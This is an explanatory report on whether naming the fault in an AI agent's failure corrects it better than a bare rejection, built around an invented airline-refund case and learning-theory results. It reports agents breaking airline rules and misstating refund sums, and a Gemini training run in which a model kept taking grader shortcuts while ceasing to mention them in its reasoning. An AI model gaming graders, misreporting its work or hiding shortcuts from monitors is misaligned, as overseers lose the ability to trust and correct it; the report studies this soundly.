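# Written critiques of AI agent failures: whether naming the fault corrects behavior more precisely than a bare rejection

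## Agent failures, bare rejections and written critiques

A language-model agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps, using the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It calls tools (a search, a database lookup, a payment), reads what they return and picks its next action. When an agent fails, its developers can mark the attempt as wrong without saying why, which is a bare rejection, or someone can write down what was wrong, which is a critique. A critique takes more work to produce and may be mistaken, but it names the fault, the feature of the attempt that made it a failure. In principle, the agent can then change that one thing and leave the rest of its behavior alone. Whether agents learn this way has to be tested, and the question is fairly new. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put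 the relevant literature at a handful of papers in early 2020 and several hundred now.

In AI research, a model's policy is how it chooses its next action from what it has seen. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every action the agent took and every result it saw. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. For example, an agent can finish by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

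### How anyone notices a failure

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where something broke. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and end in a wrong or unsafe result. Someone then has to look for the failure. A customer may complain, though Anthropic says users rarely explain why something failed. A developer may have written an automatic test, which is inexpensive to run and consistent but covers only what the developer thought to check. Or a person or a second language model may read the trajectory and grade it. This takes longer but is the most likely to yield a reason, which is why OpenAI's developer documentation recommends grading whole trajectories.

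Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used automatic test for customer service. Its airline half consists of a database with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, thirteen tools, a written rulebook, and 50 tasks in which a language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that a correct attempt would have left, and checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information. Each check yields 1 or 0, and the reward is the product:

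$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

A single miss anywhere gives a score of 0. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many different models, regularly runs the airline tasks from the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), and its page on the benchmark describes several failures by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In one run, the agent looked up a booking that the rules did not allow it to cancel, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another, it made five cabin downgrades correctly but told the customer that the saving was $14,965, when it was $23,553. In a third, it sent the same faulty payment request dozens of times until the run hit its 200-step limit. All three runs scored 0, so a developer who sees only the score cannot tell whether the agent broke a rule, got a sum wrong or kept repeating a faulty request.

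Sometimes an agent's score of zero is wrong because the task is defective. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks covers only 26 of the 50, because the rest had wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or similar defects. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists airline tasks whose expected answer is a cancellation that the stated rules forbid. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found 17 loopholes in the airline and retail rulebooks from the text alone, five of which also appeared in tasks that agents had failed. On tasks like these, an agent can score zero for obeying the rules, and a critic who trusts that score will look for a fault that does not exist.

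### One refund and four suspicions

Consider an invented case, close to the ones above. A customer's plans have changed, and the customer asks an airline's service agent for the money back on a $620 ticket. The trajectory is short:

1. The agent looks up the reservation. The record gives the price, the type of fare and the credit card that paid for it.
2. The agent calls the refund tool, sending $620 to that card. The tool reports success.
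3. The agent tells the customer that the money will arrive in five to seven business days.

The airline marks the attempt as failed. Someone reading the record could reasonably suspect any of four faults:

- **A:** the agent did not check the fare rules.
- **B:** it refunded to a card instead of a voucher.
- **C:** it refunded over $500 without approval.
- **D:** it promised the customer a processing time.

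The agent did all four of these things, but only A is the fault. The ticket was non-refundable, as the fare rules would have shown. This airline allows card refunds, unapproved refunds of this size and quoted processing times, but a reader can't tell that from the trajectory without knowing the airline's policies.

The mistake is realistic. The refund went through because the tool does not check the fare rules, and the τ-bench rulebook includes a warning about this gap in its cancellation tool. The false suspicions are realistic too, because refund rules differ between companies. τ-bench's airline sends refunds to the original payment method, so a card refund would also be correct there, but another airline might require vouchers. Agents cannot reliably replace the rulebook with common sense. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the best model in their 2024 tests, without the rules, its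 success on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, its success fell by only 4.4 points.

The airline could now give the agent a bare rejection, such as "Incorrect" or a reward of zero. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a study of feedback on reasoning problems, used "The generated solution is incorrect" as its least informative kind of feedback. Another version added the right answer, and another evaluated the solution step by step. For the refund agent, a bare rejection does not rule out any of the four suspicions.

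A vague critique might be "You did not handle this refund properly." That could refer about equally well to the unchecked fare rules, the card or the missing approval, and less plausibly to the promised processing time. An agent that tried to follow it might well start issuing vouchers instead of refunds.

A precise critique could look like this:

> This attempt failed. At step 2 you issued the refund without checking the fare rules. The ticket was non-refundable, and the refund tool does not check this. Look up the fare rules before you call the refund tool, and decline if they do not allow a refund. This applies to every refund request, but not to rebookings or seat changes.

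It has six parts, and a critic can supply or omit almost any of them separately.

| Part | In the refund critique | What the agent can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The attempt failed | That something has to change |
| Place | Step 2 | Which action to look at |
| Fault | It did not check the fare rules | What made the attempt a failure |
| Reason | The ticket was non-refundable and the tool does not check | Why the omission mattered |
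| Fix | Look up the rules first, decline if they forbid a refund | What to do instead |
| Scope | Every refund request, but no rebookings or seat changes | Where the correction applies |

Education researchers have drawn similar distinctions between kinds of feedback for decades. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which applies their work to language models, cites a 1989 division of feedback into verification (right or wrong) and elaboration (everything else). A bare rejection provides only verification. The paper also argues that the scores and rankings developers commonly train on convey little, since knowing that one answer beat another reveals neither how good either was nor how to improve it. But it does not simply favor more feedback, and also cites a review of human learners in which feedback harmed performance in 38% of the cases analyzed.

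The parts may not all help, either. Nelson and Schunn (2009), in *The nature of feedback*, coded 1,073 comments that students wrote on each other's essays. Comments that offered a solution or located the problem went with better understanding by the writer, and understanding in turn went with acting on the comment. Explanations of the problem went with *worse* understanding. These are correlations among students, so they are weak evidence about language models. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the "reason" row earns its place. (Nelson and Schunn also use "scope" differently, for whether a comment concerns a detail or the whole essay. Here it means the set of situations in which a correction should apply.)

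The faulty step is easy to identify when there are only three, but real trajectories can run to hundreds of steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a single early decision may have caused the failure. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) tested a method for finding that decisive step when several agents work together. At best, it picked the right step in 46.0% of the failures in an algorithm-generated collection and 29.1% in a harder, hand-crafted one. Knowing the step is not enough to identify the fault, because step 2 of the refund contains the skipped check, the card and the missing approval. To help reviewers make such distinctions, *AgentRx* (2026) gives them a checklist. One item, which covers a fault much like A, is whether the agent went ahead without a specific piece of information it needed.

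### Where feedback can act

Feedback can change what a language model does next by changing either the text in its context or its weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

If the airline adds the critique to the text given to the agent, the agent reads "look up the fare rules" before its next attempt and may comply. The model doesn't change, so without the critique in its text it will behave as before. The airline can extend the effect by saving the lesson as a written rule and showing it to the agent in later tasks. If the airline instead uses the feedback to adjust the model's weights, the agent needs no reminder. The model then uses the adjusted weights in every later conversation, including those unrelated to refunds.

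Developers can adjust a model's weights in several ways. In **supervised fine-tuning**, they first have to write or find examples of good responses, then adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce them. For the refund agent, these examples could be trajectories in which it looks up the fare rules and then declines.

In **reinforcement learning from a scalar reward**, each of the model's own attempts receives a single number, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a model that answers "21" to an arithmetic question and learns that this is wrong, but not whether it got the order of operations wrong or made an arithmetic error. Even when a judge has written detailed comments, standard methods reduce them to one number before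 training, and *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) argues that this can discard useful information.

**Distillation** trains a "student" model to match a "teacher" model's output, often by matching the probabilities the teacher gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word). In the on-policy version, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores each token, so the training signal can show where the attempt went wrong. Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each move. The teacher can be the same model with extra text, such as a critique, in its prompt. Self-distillation trains the model to act without that text as it does with it.

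### Accurate change and narrow change

After the refund agent receives feedback, whether a bare rejection or a written critique, the change in its behavior is *accurate* if it corrects the true fault, so that the agent now checks the fare rules whenever a customer asks for a refund. The change is *narrow* if little else changes. The agent should still refund tickets that qualify, pay refunds to the card, handle a $620 refund without asking for approval, and quote the processing time. It should also handle seat changes as before.

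An agent's change can be accurate without being narrow. If the agent refuses every refund, it will never again issue one without checking, but customers with refundable tickets get nothing. If it checks the fare rules only when the ticket costs exactly $620, the change is very narrow but hardly accurate. If it switches to vouchers and still doesn't check the rules, it keeps the fault and drops something that was fine. A bare rejection gives the agent no reason to prefer the right change to any of these, which is the basic case for naming the fault. How much each kind of feedback rules out can be calculated.

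Measuring either property takes repeated runs. In OpenRouter's tests, the model that made the forbidden cancellation refused the same request on another run, with no feedback in between. A single good attempt after a critique therefore proves little, and a short streak proves only slightly more. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time still has about a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row. Evaluators need to compare how often the fault occurs before and after the feedback.

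Software engineers have long tested whether a repair fixes the fault and whether it breaks anything else. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, a repair must pass both the tests that failed before and those that already passed. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes some methods for training on written feedback that try to meet the second requirement by constraining changes in unrelated contexts. Conversational agents often lack tests for that requirement. When Anthropic adjusted how readily Claude searches the web, the team needed questions that called for a search and questions that Claude should answer from what it already knew, and getting the balance right took many rounds.

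On airline benchmark tasks where the right answer is to refuse, an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. OpenRouter points out that an agent that refused every customer would score just as well on those tasks. The corrected refund agent that now refuses everybody will likewise appear fixed in a test that uses only non-refundable tickets.

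## What naming the fault adds to a rejection

The airline's agent skipped the fare rules (A), paid the money to a card (B), refunded more than $500 without approval (C) and promised a processing time (D). Suppose that exactly one of these is the fault, that the agent considers all four equally likely, and that whoever gives the feedback tells the truth. Information theory then offers a simple measure of how much the agent still has to find out. One bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin, and *n* equally likely possibilities amount to

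$$H = \log_2 n \ \text{bits}$$

After a bare rejection, all four faults remain possible, so the agent has 2 bits of uncertainty and a one-in-four chance of guessing right. "Take more care with refunds" rules out the processing-time fault, which concerns what the agent told the customer, not the refund itself. That leaves three possible faults and 1.58 bits of uncertainty. "You did not check the fare rules" identifies the fault, which reduces the uncertainty to zero.

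| Feedback | Faults still possible | Uncertainty | Chance that the first guess is right | Wrong guesses on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | A, B, C, D | 2 bits | 25% | 1.5 |
| "Take more care with refunds" | A, B, C | 1.58 bits | 33% | 1 |
| "You did not check the fare rules" | A | 0 bits | 100% | 0 |

The last column assumes the agent changes one habit at a time and learns after each change whether it has fixed the fault. The vague critique removes 0.42 of the 2 bits of uncertainty and prevents half a wrong guess on average. Naming only step 2 does no better because it leaves the same three possible faults.

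An agent that tests questionable features one at a time will make 1.5 wrong guesses on average when there are four of them. A long trajectory can contain far more, and with 100 the average rises to 49.5.

The agent could also change all four habits at once instead of guessing which one was at fault. It will then pass a retry on the same non-refundable ticket, and the verdict of "correct" gives it no reason to undo the three needless changes. The next customer with a refundable ticket waits for an approval that the airline never required, then gets a voucher.

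Naming the fault helps most when the agent would have guessed badly. An agent that knows something about airlines might give the skipped check a 70% chance and the other three faults 10% each. It starts with only 1.36 bits of uncertainty, so on average it has less to learn from a critic. But if the agent is confidently wrong and gives the skipped check only 10%, learning that the skipped check is the fault is worth 3.3 bits, more than in the original case.

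A critique of A clears B, C and D only if we assume that the attempt has a single fault. Even when the agent has zero bits of doubt about the fault, it may still be unsure whether to check the fare rules before a seat change.

### Naming the feature that separates two cases

The older theorems about this kind of feedback concern a learner that sorts cases into classes. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, studied a teacher who corrects a wrong answer and also names one feature that explains the correction. In their example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse the learner has seen before. The teacher replies that it is a fish and that, unlike the horse, it lives in water. This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It couldn't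 separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too.

A learner approves a refund because the request looks like one it approved last week. The teacher tells it to decline because this ticket, unlike last week's, is non-refundable.

The theorem assumes that all cases fall into *m* groups that the learner can't see. Every case in a group has the same correct label. For any two groups with different labels, some single feature holds for every member of one and no member of the other. The learner keeps a default answer and a list of rules, each of which is a set of conditions with a label attached. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the learner adds one condition to it, the absence of the feature that the teacher named. When the default gives a wrong answer, the learner writes a new rule whose only condition is the named feature. Under these assumptions the learner makes at most

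$$m^2 \ \text{mistakes}$$

over its whole lifetime. The proof is mostly counting. Each mistake adds exactly one condition to the list. The list never holds more than one rule per group, so there are at most *m* rules. And no rule needs more than *m* conditions, because each new one shuts out at least one whole group for good. For ten groups the limit is 100 mistakes, and it stays at 100 whether a case has twenty features or twenty million. Dasgupta and colleagues also proved that the limit is nearly tight for this method: in the worst case it makes at least (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2 mistakes, which is 36 for ten groups.

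How the learner makes each correction matters as much here as the number of mistakes. It edits one rule and leaves the others unchanged. The edit doesn't affect cases that the rule handled properly, because no member of the group the rule was meant to cover has the named feature. In the refund example, the learner stops approving non-refundable tickets, and its approval rule still covers refundable ones. This is about the closest the theory comes to guaranteeing a narrow change, and it depends on the teacher naming a feature that does separate the groups.

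Dasgupta and colleagues tried the method on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features and seven classes. In the run they report, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly, even though the program acting as teacher picked at random among the features that separated the two animals. They did not compare this learner with one given only labels, so the experiment only illustrates the method.

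Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) later proved a theorem about that comparison in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*. They constructed a problem in which the gap between the two kinds of feedback is as large as it could be. In the airline example, each ticket has an endless list of yes-or-no properties, and exactly one of them, unknown to the learner, decides whether the airline will refund it. The learner declines every request and compares each ticket to one whose properties are all "no". Eventually it declines a ticket that should be refunded, and the teacher names the property that made the difference. The learner then knows the deciding property and makes no more mistakes.

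A learner told only "right" or "wrong" can keep making mistakes forever on this problem. However many verdicts it has collected, infinitely many properties still fit them all. An opponent who chooses the tickets can always find one on which those properties disagree, then declare the learner's answer wrong without contradicting any earlier verdict. The gap is smaller when the list of properties is finite. If a ticket has 1,024 properties, a careful learner can discard at least half of the remaining candidates after each mistake, so it needs at most ten mistakes, while a learner told the fault needs one.

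But a true feature can also be useless. Bar Oz and colleagues proved that if the teacher names a feature that does no more than identify the case itself, the best possible learner makes exactly as many mistakes as with labels alone. "You should have declined because this was reservation 4417" is a truthful critique that separates this reservation from every other one. It says nothing about the next reservation. So the benefit comes from naming a feature that other cases share, and a longer or more specific comment doesn't necessarily do that. (The teacher need not be perfect, either: Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, proved that learning remains possible when the teacher sometimes errs.)

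### How much faster than reward

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes a task closer to what an agent does than sorting animals. The agent chooses an action, reads feedback in words, and tries again. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the agent never sees it and has to work out from the words alone which actions are good.

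The agent does this by elimination. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each describing the task fully enough to determine the reward for any action. For the refund agent, one hypothesis might be that the airline forbids refunds on some fares, and another that it forbids refunds to cards. After each piece of feedback, the agent checks which hypotheses are consistent with it. "You did not check the fare rules" counts against the hypothesis about cards. If all the surviving hypotheses agree on a best action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it tries the action that is best under the most optimistic one. This generalizes the calculation with four suspicions.

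Xu and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the total reward that the agent loses over *T* attempts compared with always choosing the best action. For their algorithm, HELiX, they prove that regret grows no faster than

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}\right)$$

where *N* counts the hypotheses that the agent can meaningfully tell apart, and the symbol in front means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Since *T* has an exponent below 1, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. The quantity *d*, which the paper calls the transfer eluder dimension, captures how informative the feedback is. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of actions in which the reward of each new action is still uncertain after all the feedback on the earlier ones. Informative feedback makes *d* small.

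One of their examples compares four kinds of feedback on the same problem. The agent must find a correct solution of *L* steps, with *n* options at each step. The right-hand column gives the numbers for five steps with ten options each, again ignoring constants.

| Feedback on an attempt | Size of *d* | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps were correct | $n^L$ | 100,000 |
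| Which step was the first wrong one | $nL$ | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 |

With only a pass or fail, the agent may have to try every combination. Knowing where the first mistake is lets it settle the steps one at a time, which accounts for most of the reduction in attempts. It still has to search among the options at the wrong step, unless the critique also supplies the correction. The gap is even larger when the answer is a string of yes-or-no choices and the critic marks each one as right or wrong. For 20 choices, *d* is 1, whereas learning from reward alone could take over a million attempts.

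Going by this table, a teacher does best to give the answer without naming the fault when the agent attempts the same problem repeatedly. But an airline's agent moves on to other customers. A demonstration of declining one request may not show whether the reason was the fare, the price or the card, so the agent may not know what to do with the next ticket. A reason or a statement of scope is meant to supply that information.

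Written feedback also has no advantage over a reward in some conditions. Feedback that says only "incorrect" gives the agent the same information as the reward, which is the case in the first row of the table. Xu and colleagues prove that *d* is never larger than the corresponding measure for learning from reward, provided that the feedback lets the agent tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Without that condition the guarantee does not hold, and if the feedback is random text, *d* is infinite. A critic who commented only on the refund agent's tone, however accurately, would teach it nothing about fares, so a plain pass or fail would be more useful.

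With an exponent of 3/4, the regret bound grows faster than the square root of *T* that standard algorithms achieve when they see their rewards. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how little they assume about the way the agent checks its hypotheses, and they recover the square root when they assume more. The value of *d* can also overstate a problem's difficulty. If the feedback announces the best action, *d* can be infinite in some problems that the agent solves in one step. So the theorem supports the claim that an agent *can* learn enormously faster from informative words than from reward, but it doesn't measure how much any particular critique helps. Xu and colleagues also note that nobody can estimate *d* directly when the learner is a language model.

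### Features that always occur together

An agent that receives only a bare rejection can still vary its behavior and learn from the next verdict. This doesn't help if the features that might explain the rejection always occur together. Suppose that every non-refundable ticket in the agent's training costs over $500 and every refundable one costs less. An agent that learns to refuse expensive refunds will score perfectly. Even a thousand more verdicts on such tickets won't help it learn whether price or refundability matters.

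In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested what an explanation does in this situation. They used simple simulated rooms to train reinforcement-learning agents that began with no knowledge of language. Each room contained several objects, and the agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. During training, the right object was unique in color, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture, while a fourth was not unique in anything. The agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

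Four groups of agents were trained with the same rewards. One group received no explanations. In the other three, the environment also explained the agents' choices during training, and these explanations referred only to color in one group, only to shape in another and only to texture in the third. In the test, agents trained without explanations tended to go by color, the easiest feature to learn. More than 85% of the time, agents trained with explanations went by the feature their explanations had mentioned.

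This is the clearest demonstration in this report that naming a feature can determine how a learner generalizes when the rewards alone can't. It also fits the earlier calculation that a critique helps most when the agent's own first guess is wrong. Without explanations, these agents generalized by color, and an explanation about texture moved them away from it.

In related tests, Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations responding to what the agent had just done helped much more than those describing something in the room. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms had no benefit, so the extra text itself was not what helped. The explanations also helped only if the agents learned to *predict* them during training. Giving the agents the same sentences to read did not help and could even interfere.

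That last finding is a reason not to apply the experiment's results directly to current language models. A current model can often follow a sentence it has never seen at once, whereas these agents needed many repetitions of similar explanations to learn the words and the task together. The confounded test also used only three training runs per group. The design still applies to language-model agents. A developer could train an agent on cases where the features agree, name one of those features, and test the agent on cases where they disagree. For refunds, the test would include cheap non-refundable tickets and expensive refundable ones.

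*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a recent training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that satisfy the grader without properly doing the task, accidentally reached the reasoning the model writes out before its answer. The penalty could then apply to either taking a shortcut or mentioning one, and nobody specified which was at fault. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

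Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, so the model had not become more honest about its work or more diligent. A model could lower its penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and this one did the second. Google has some evidence that the penalty was responsible, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible.

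The run was small and not part of any production model. The accident illustrates the ambiguity in a penalty. But Google did not train another copy with a critique such as "the shortcut is the fault, and mentioning it is fine", so we can't tell from this run whether a written critique would have prevented the change.

### What the argument asks of the learner

The case for naming the fault depends on a learner that understands the critique, believes it and can act on it. In the theorems, the learner does so by definition. The learner that Dasgupta and colleagues describe inserts the named feature into a rule. It can't misread "lives in water", decide that the teacher is mistaken, or forget the rule when it next sees a seahorse. A language model can fail in all three ways, and may skip the fare rules again even after restating the critique correctly.

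Xu and colleagues state the first requirement explicitly, which is that their agent must be able to tell reliably whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. Occasional misreadings do little harm if they cancel out, but a systematic error adds a loss that keeps accumulating however many attempts the agent makes. That loss grows with the square root of the error, so an average error of 0.01 on their scale from 0 to 1 becomes a term on the order of 0.1.

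To see whether a real model comes near this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the guessing game Battleship and checked ten games by hand. The model's hypotheses included the true explanation of the feedback at about 96% of the steps. This is encouraging, though "hit" and "miss" on a grid are much easier to interpret than a comment about refunds. Even here, having the information was not enough, since the model generally earned less when simply prompted to reason and then act than when HELiX made it write down several hypotheses and choose between them.

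Newer work also supports this. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) presents TRACE, a method that extracts possible requirements from the feedback and tests each one before relying on it. On a movie-recommendation task, a version of TRACE succeeded 73% of the time within 20 attempts and 86% within 60, while the best results from prompting methods were 42% and 48%. In tests on the code-breaking game Mastermind, using the feedback to identify the likely requirement saved more trials as the number of candidates grew, as one would expect from the arithmetic. An agent can therefore benefit from a critique such as "you did not check the fare rules" without assuming it is correct, by treating it as a strong lead and using some extra attempts to test it.

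One reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* objected that the method seems to shift all the effort of finding the right features from the learner to the user. The objection also applies to the refund example. The critic who writes "you did not check the fare rules" supplies the 2 bits that the agent lacked. To write that truthfully, the critic had to know that this ticket was non-refundable and that the card, the amount and the processing time were all in order.

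## Who writes the critique, and how often it is right

Few critics have all the information that the refund critique required. The customer hasn't read the airline's rulebook, the refund tool reported success, and a language model given the trajectory may not have the fare rules, because the agent didn't look them up. An airline employee could check all four suspicions, but not for every conversation.

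### Users and paid experts

Users know what they wanted, and their comments cost the company nothing. But users see little of the agent's trajectory and report only the faults that bother them. For example, a customer who is refunded $620 by mistake for a non-refundable ticket has no reason to complain.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much users' comments help models revise their answers in ordinary chats rather than agent tasks. Two models revised answers from 1,000 real conversations in which the user had objected to an answer or asked again, both with and without the user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's issue 70% of the time without the comment and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. These figures are rough because the model that graded the revisions agreed only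 weakly with human annotators on real conversations.

The grader agreed well with people in a controlled version of the experiment, which also separates a bare rejection from a named fault. Gemini 3 Flash took good answers to hard questions, many about code or mathematics, and planted one error in each, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. It then wrote three comments on each error. The table gives the share of revisions that fixed the error.

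| Comment on the answer | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Naming the fault beat a bare rejection by about 3 points for the larger model and 6 for the smaller one. Adding the fix gained another 3 points for the larger model and 15 for the smaller one. The model that had planted the errors also wrote the comments, so they were all meant to be true, and the result is close to a best case. The test also mainly measures accuracy. The annotators could not rule out that a revision had damaged some other part of the answer.

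Many real comments also don't apply to everyone who might ask the same question. A model classified only 47.9% as applying that widely, and a human reviewer accepted most of its verdicts. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. A model that learned this preference as a correction would give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta.

A model often misses what users notice, even when it is shown the repaired answer. In 215 of the real cases, Gemini 3 Flash solved the problem only when it had the user's comment. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the revisions made with and without the comment, which it was not shown, and preferred the one that solved the problem just 34% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this partly to a bias towards stylistic changes. Gemini 3 Flash was also worse at judging problems it could not fix unaided, picking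 the right revision 72.2% of the time on those and 87.7% on the others. A model may therefore be least useful as a critic on problems that a similar agent cannot fix without help.

Paid experts can read the whole trajectory, look up the company rules and rerun the code, but they are slow. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review short programs. The programmers took about 50 minutes per critique and caught fewer planted bugs than the critic models. But the models invented more bugs and raised more trivial objections than people. People working with a model fell in between. This OpenAI project built on 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues, who trained models to write critiques.

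Agent trajectories are harder to review than short programs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes tracing them by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. It adds that finding the decisive step can require a specialist and that the resulting labels are often ambiguous.

### Error messages and failed tests

Error messages take almost no effort to produce and are usually true, but silent failures like the refund don't produce any. A message also identifies where a program stopped, which may not be the part the agent needs to change.

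*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was repairing SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. The agent kept getting a correct error message about a missing module, but it stayed stuck in a loop until a critic model advised it to bypass the import and read the source code directly. Such loops are common in weaker agents. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-OSS-20B issued the same command three times in a row in 98.6% of its runs, so seeing a command's output was often not enough to make it try something else.

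Failed tests have a similar limit. They show that a program gives the wrong output for some input, but the agent still has to find the line that caused the error.

### Stronger models, and the agent itself

A language model can read a long trajectory quickly and suggest what went wrong. It costs less than an expert but can be expensive relative to the agent. When Gandhi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to advise the coding agent Qwen3-32B, the cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28.

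Language models are often wrong about where an agent's failure began, and a model that picks the wrong step will usually name the wrong fault too. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked recent models to pick the decisive step in failed runs. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate on short trajectories, which average nine steps, at 52.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate on longer ones, which average 29 steps, at 39.3%. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 35.7% on the longer set, but all scores on that set are multiples of 1/28, so it apparently held only 28 failures and the two Claude models differ by a single case.

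A model's internal activations may contain more information about a failure than its answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a classifier found the decisive step in 47.6% of the short trajectories, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The classifier was trained on labeled examples and the prompted model was not, which could explain some of the gap.

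After finding the step where an agent went wrong, a critic must still describe the fault accurately. Gandhi and colleagues had a separate model grade a sample of 132 critiques of coding agents, and it rated 67% of those by Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, as both correct and specific.

Advice of that quality can help on one kind of task and hurt on another. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, tested critics on τ³-bench, the latest version of the customer-service benchmark. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, could ask Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for advice. Its success rate rose from 50.3% to 59.7% on retail tasks but fell from 74.4% to 62.5% on airline tasks. There were only 20 airline tasks, though the agent attempted each one eight times.

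The agent can also critique itself, but this is a poor default. It has seen the whole trajectory, but it still has the gaps in knowledge that caused the failure. Kimi K3's success at answering questions from a set of supplied passages fell from 38.6% to 30.2% when it could consult a second copy of itself. In *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a version of Llama-3-8B trained on expert demonstrations critiqued its own proposed actions, and its average score on three agent tasks dropped from 51.7 to 34.1. Self-critique did help Qwen3-4B, which improved from 10.4% to 16.1% on questions that required searching Wikipedia.

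### How developers train a critic

Developers can train a model specifically to write critiques. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* followed the required format in only 43.4% of its outputs, and 19.3% contained commands that it had made up. It also gave nearly the same diagnosis every time: 330 of the 354 errors it reported were failures to verify the work. Training usually combines some of these steps:

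1. An agent attempts many tasks, and the developers save its trajectories, often stopping partway.
2. A stronger model writes a critique of each trajectory, and the developers fine-tune the critic to write similar ones.
3. The critic writes several different critiques of the same trajectory, and each one gets a score.
4. Further training makes the high-scoring critiques more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

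The critical choice in step 3 is how to score the critiques. One option is to have a judge read them, as McAleese and colleagues did with human raters and Gandhi and colleagues did with a language model. In the Gandhi study, only 29% of the small critic's output was correct and specific after step 2. Another 53% pointed in the right direction but was vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. The critic then wrote ten critiques at a time, and the judge picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity. Training on these pairs improved the results for all six coding agents tested.

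However, a judge can only reward critiques that sound right to it. A judge familiar with airlines that issue vouchers might accept "You should have issued a voucher", and the critic would then learn to write more critiques like that one.

The other option is to give the critique to the agent and see whether the agent completes the task. In Caddie, a method from Polezhaev and colleagues, the agent stops at a random step and the critic writes 16 critiques. The agent continues from that point once with each critique, and a critique scores 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Training favors the higher-scoring critiques in each group and doesn't change the agent's weights. The voucher critique would score 0, because the agent would still refund a non-refundable ticket.

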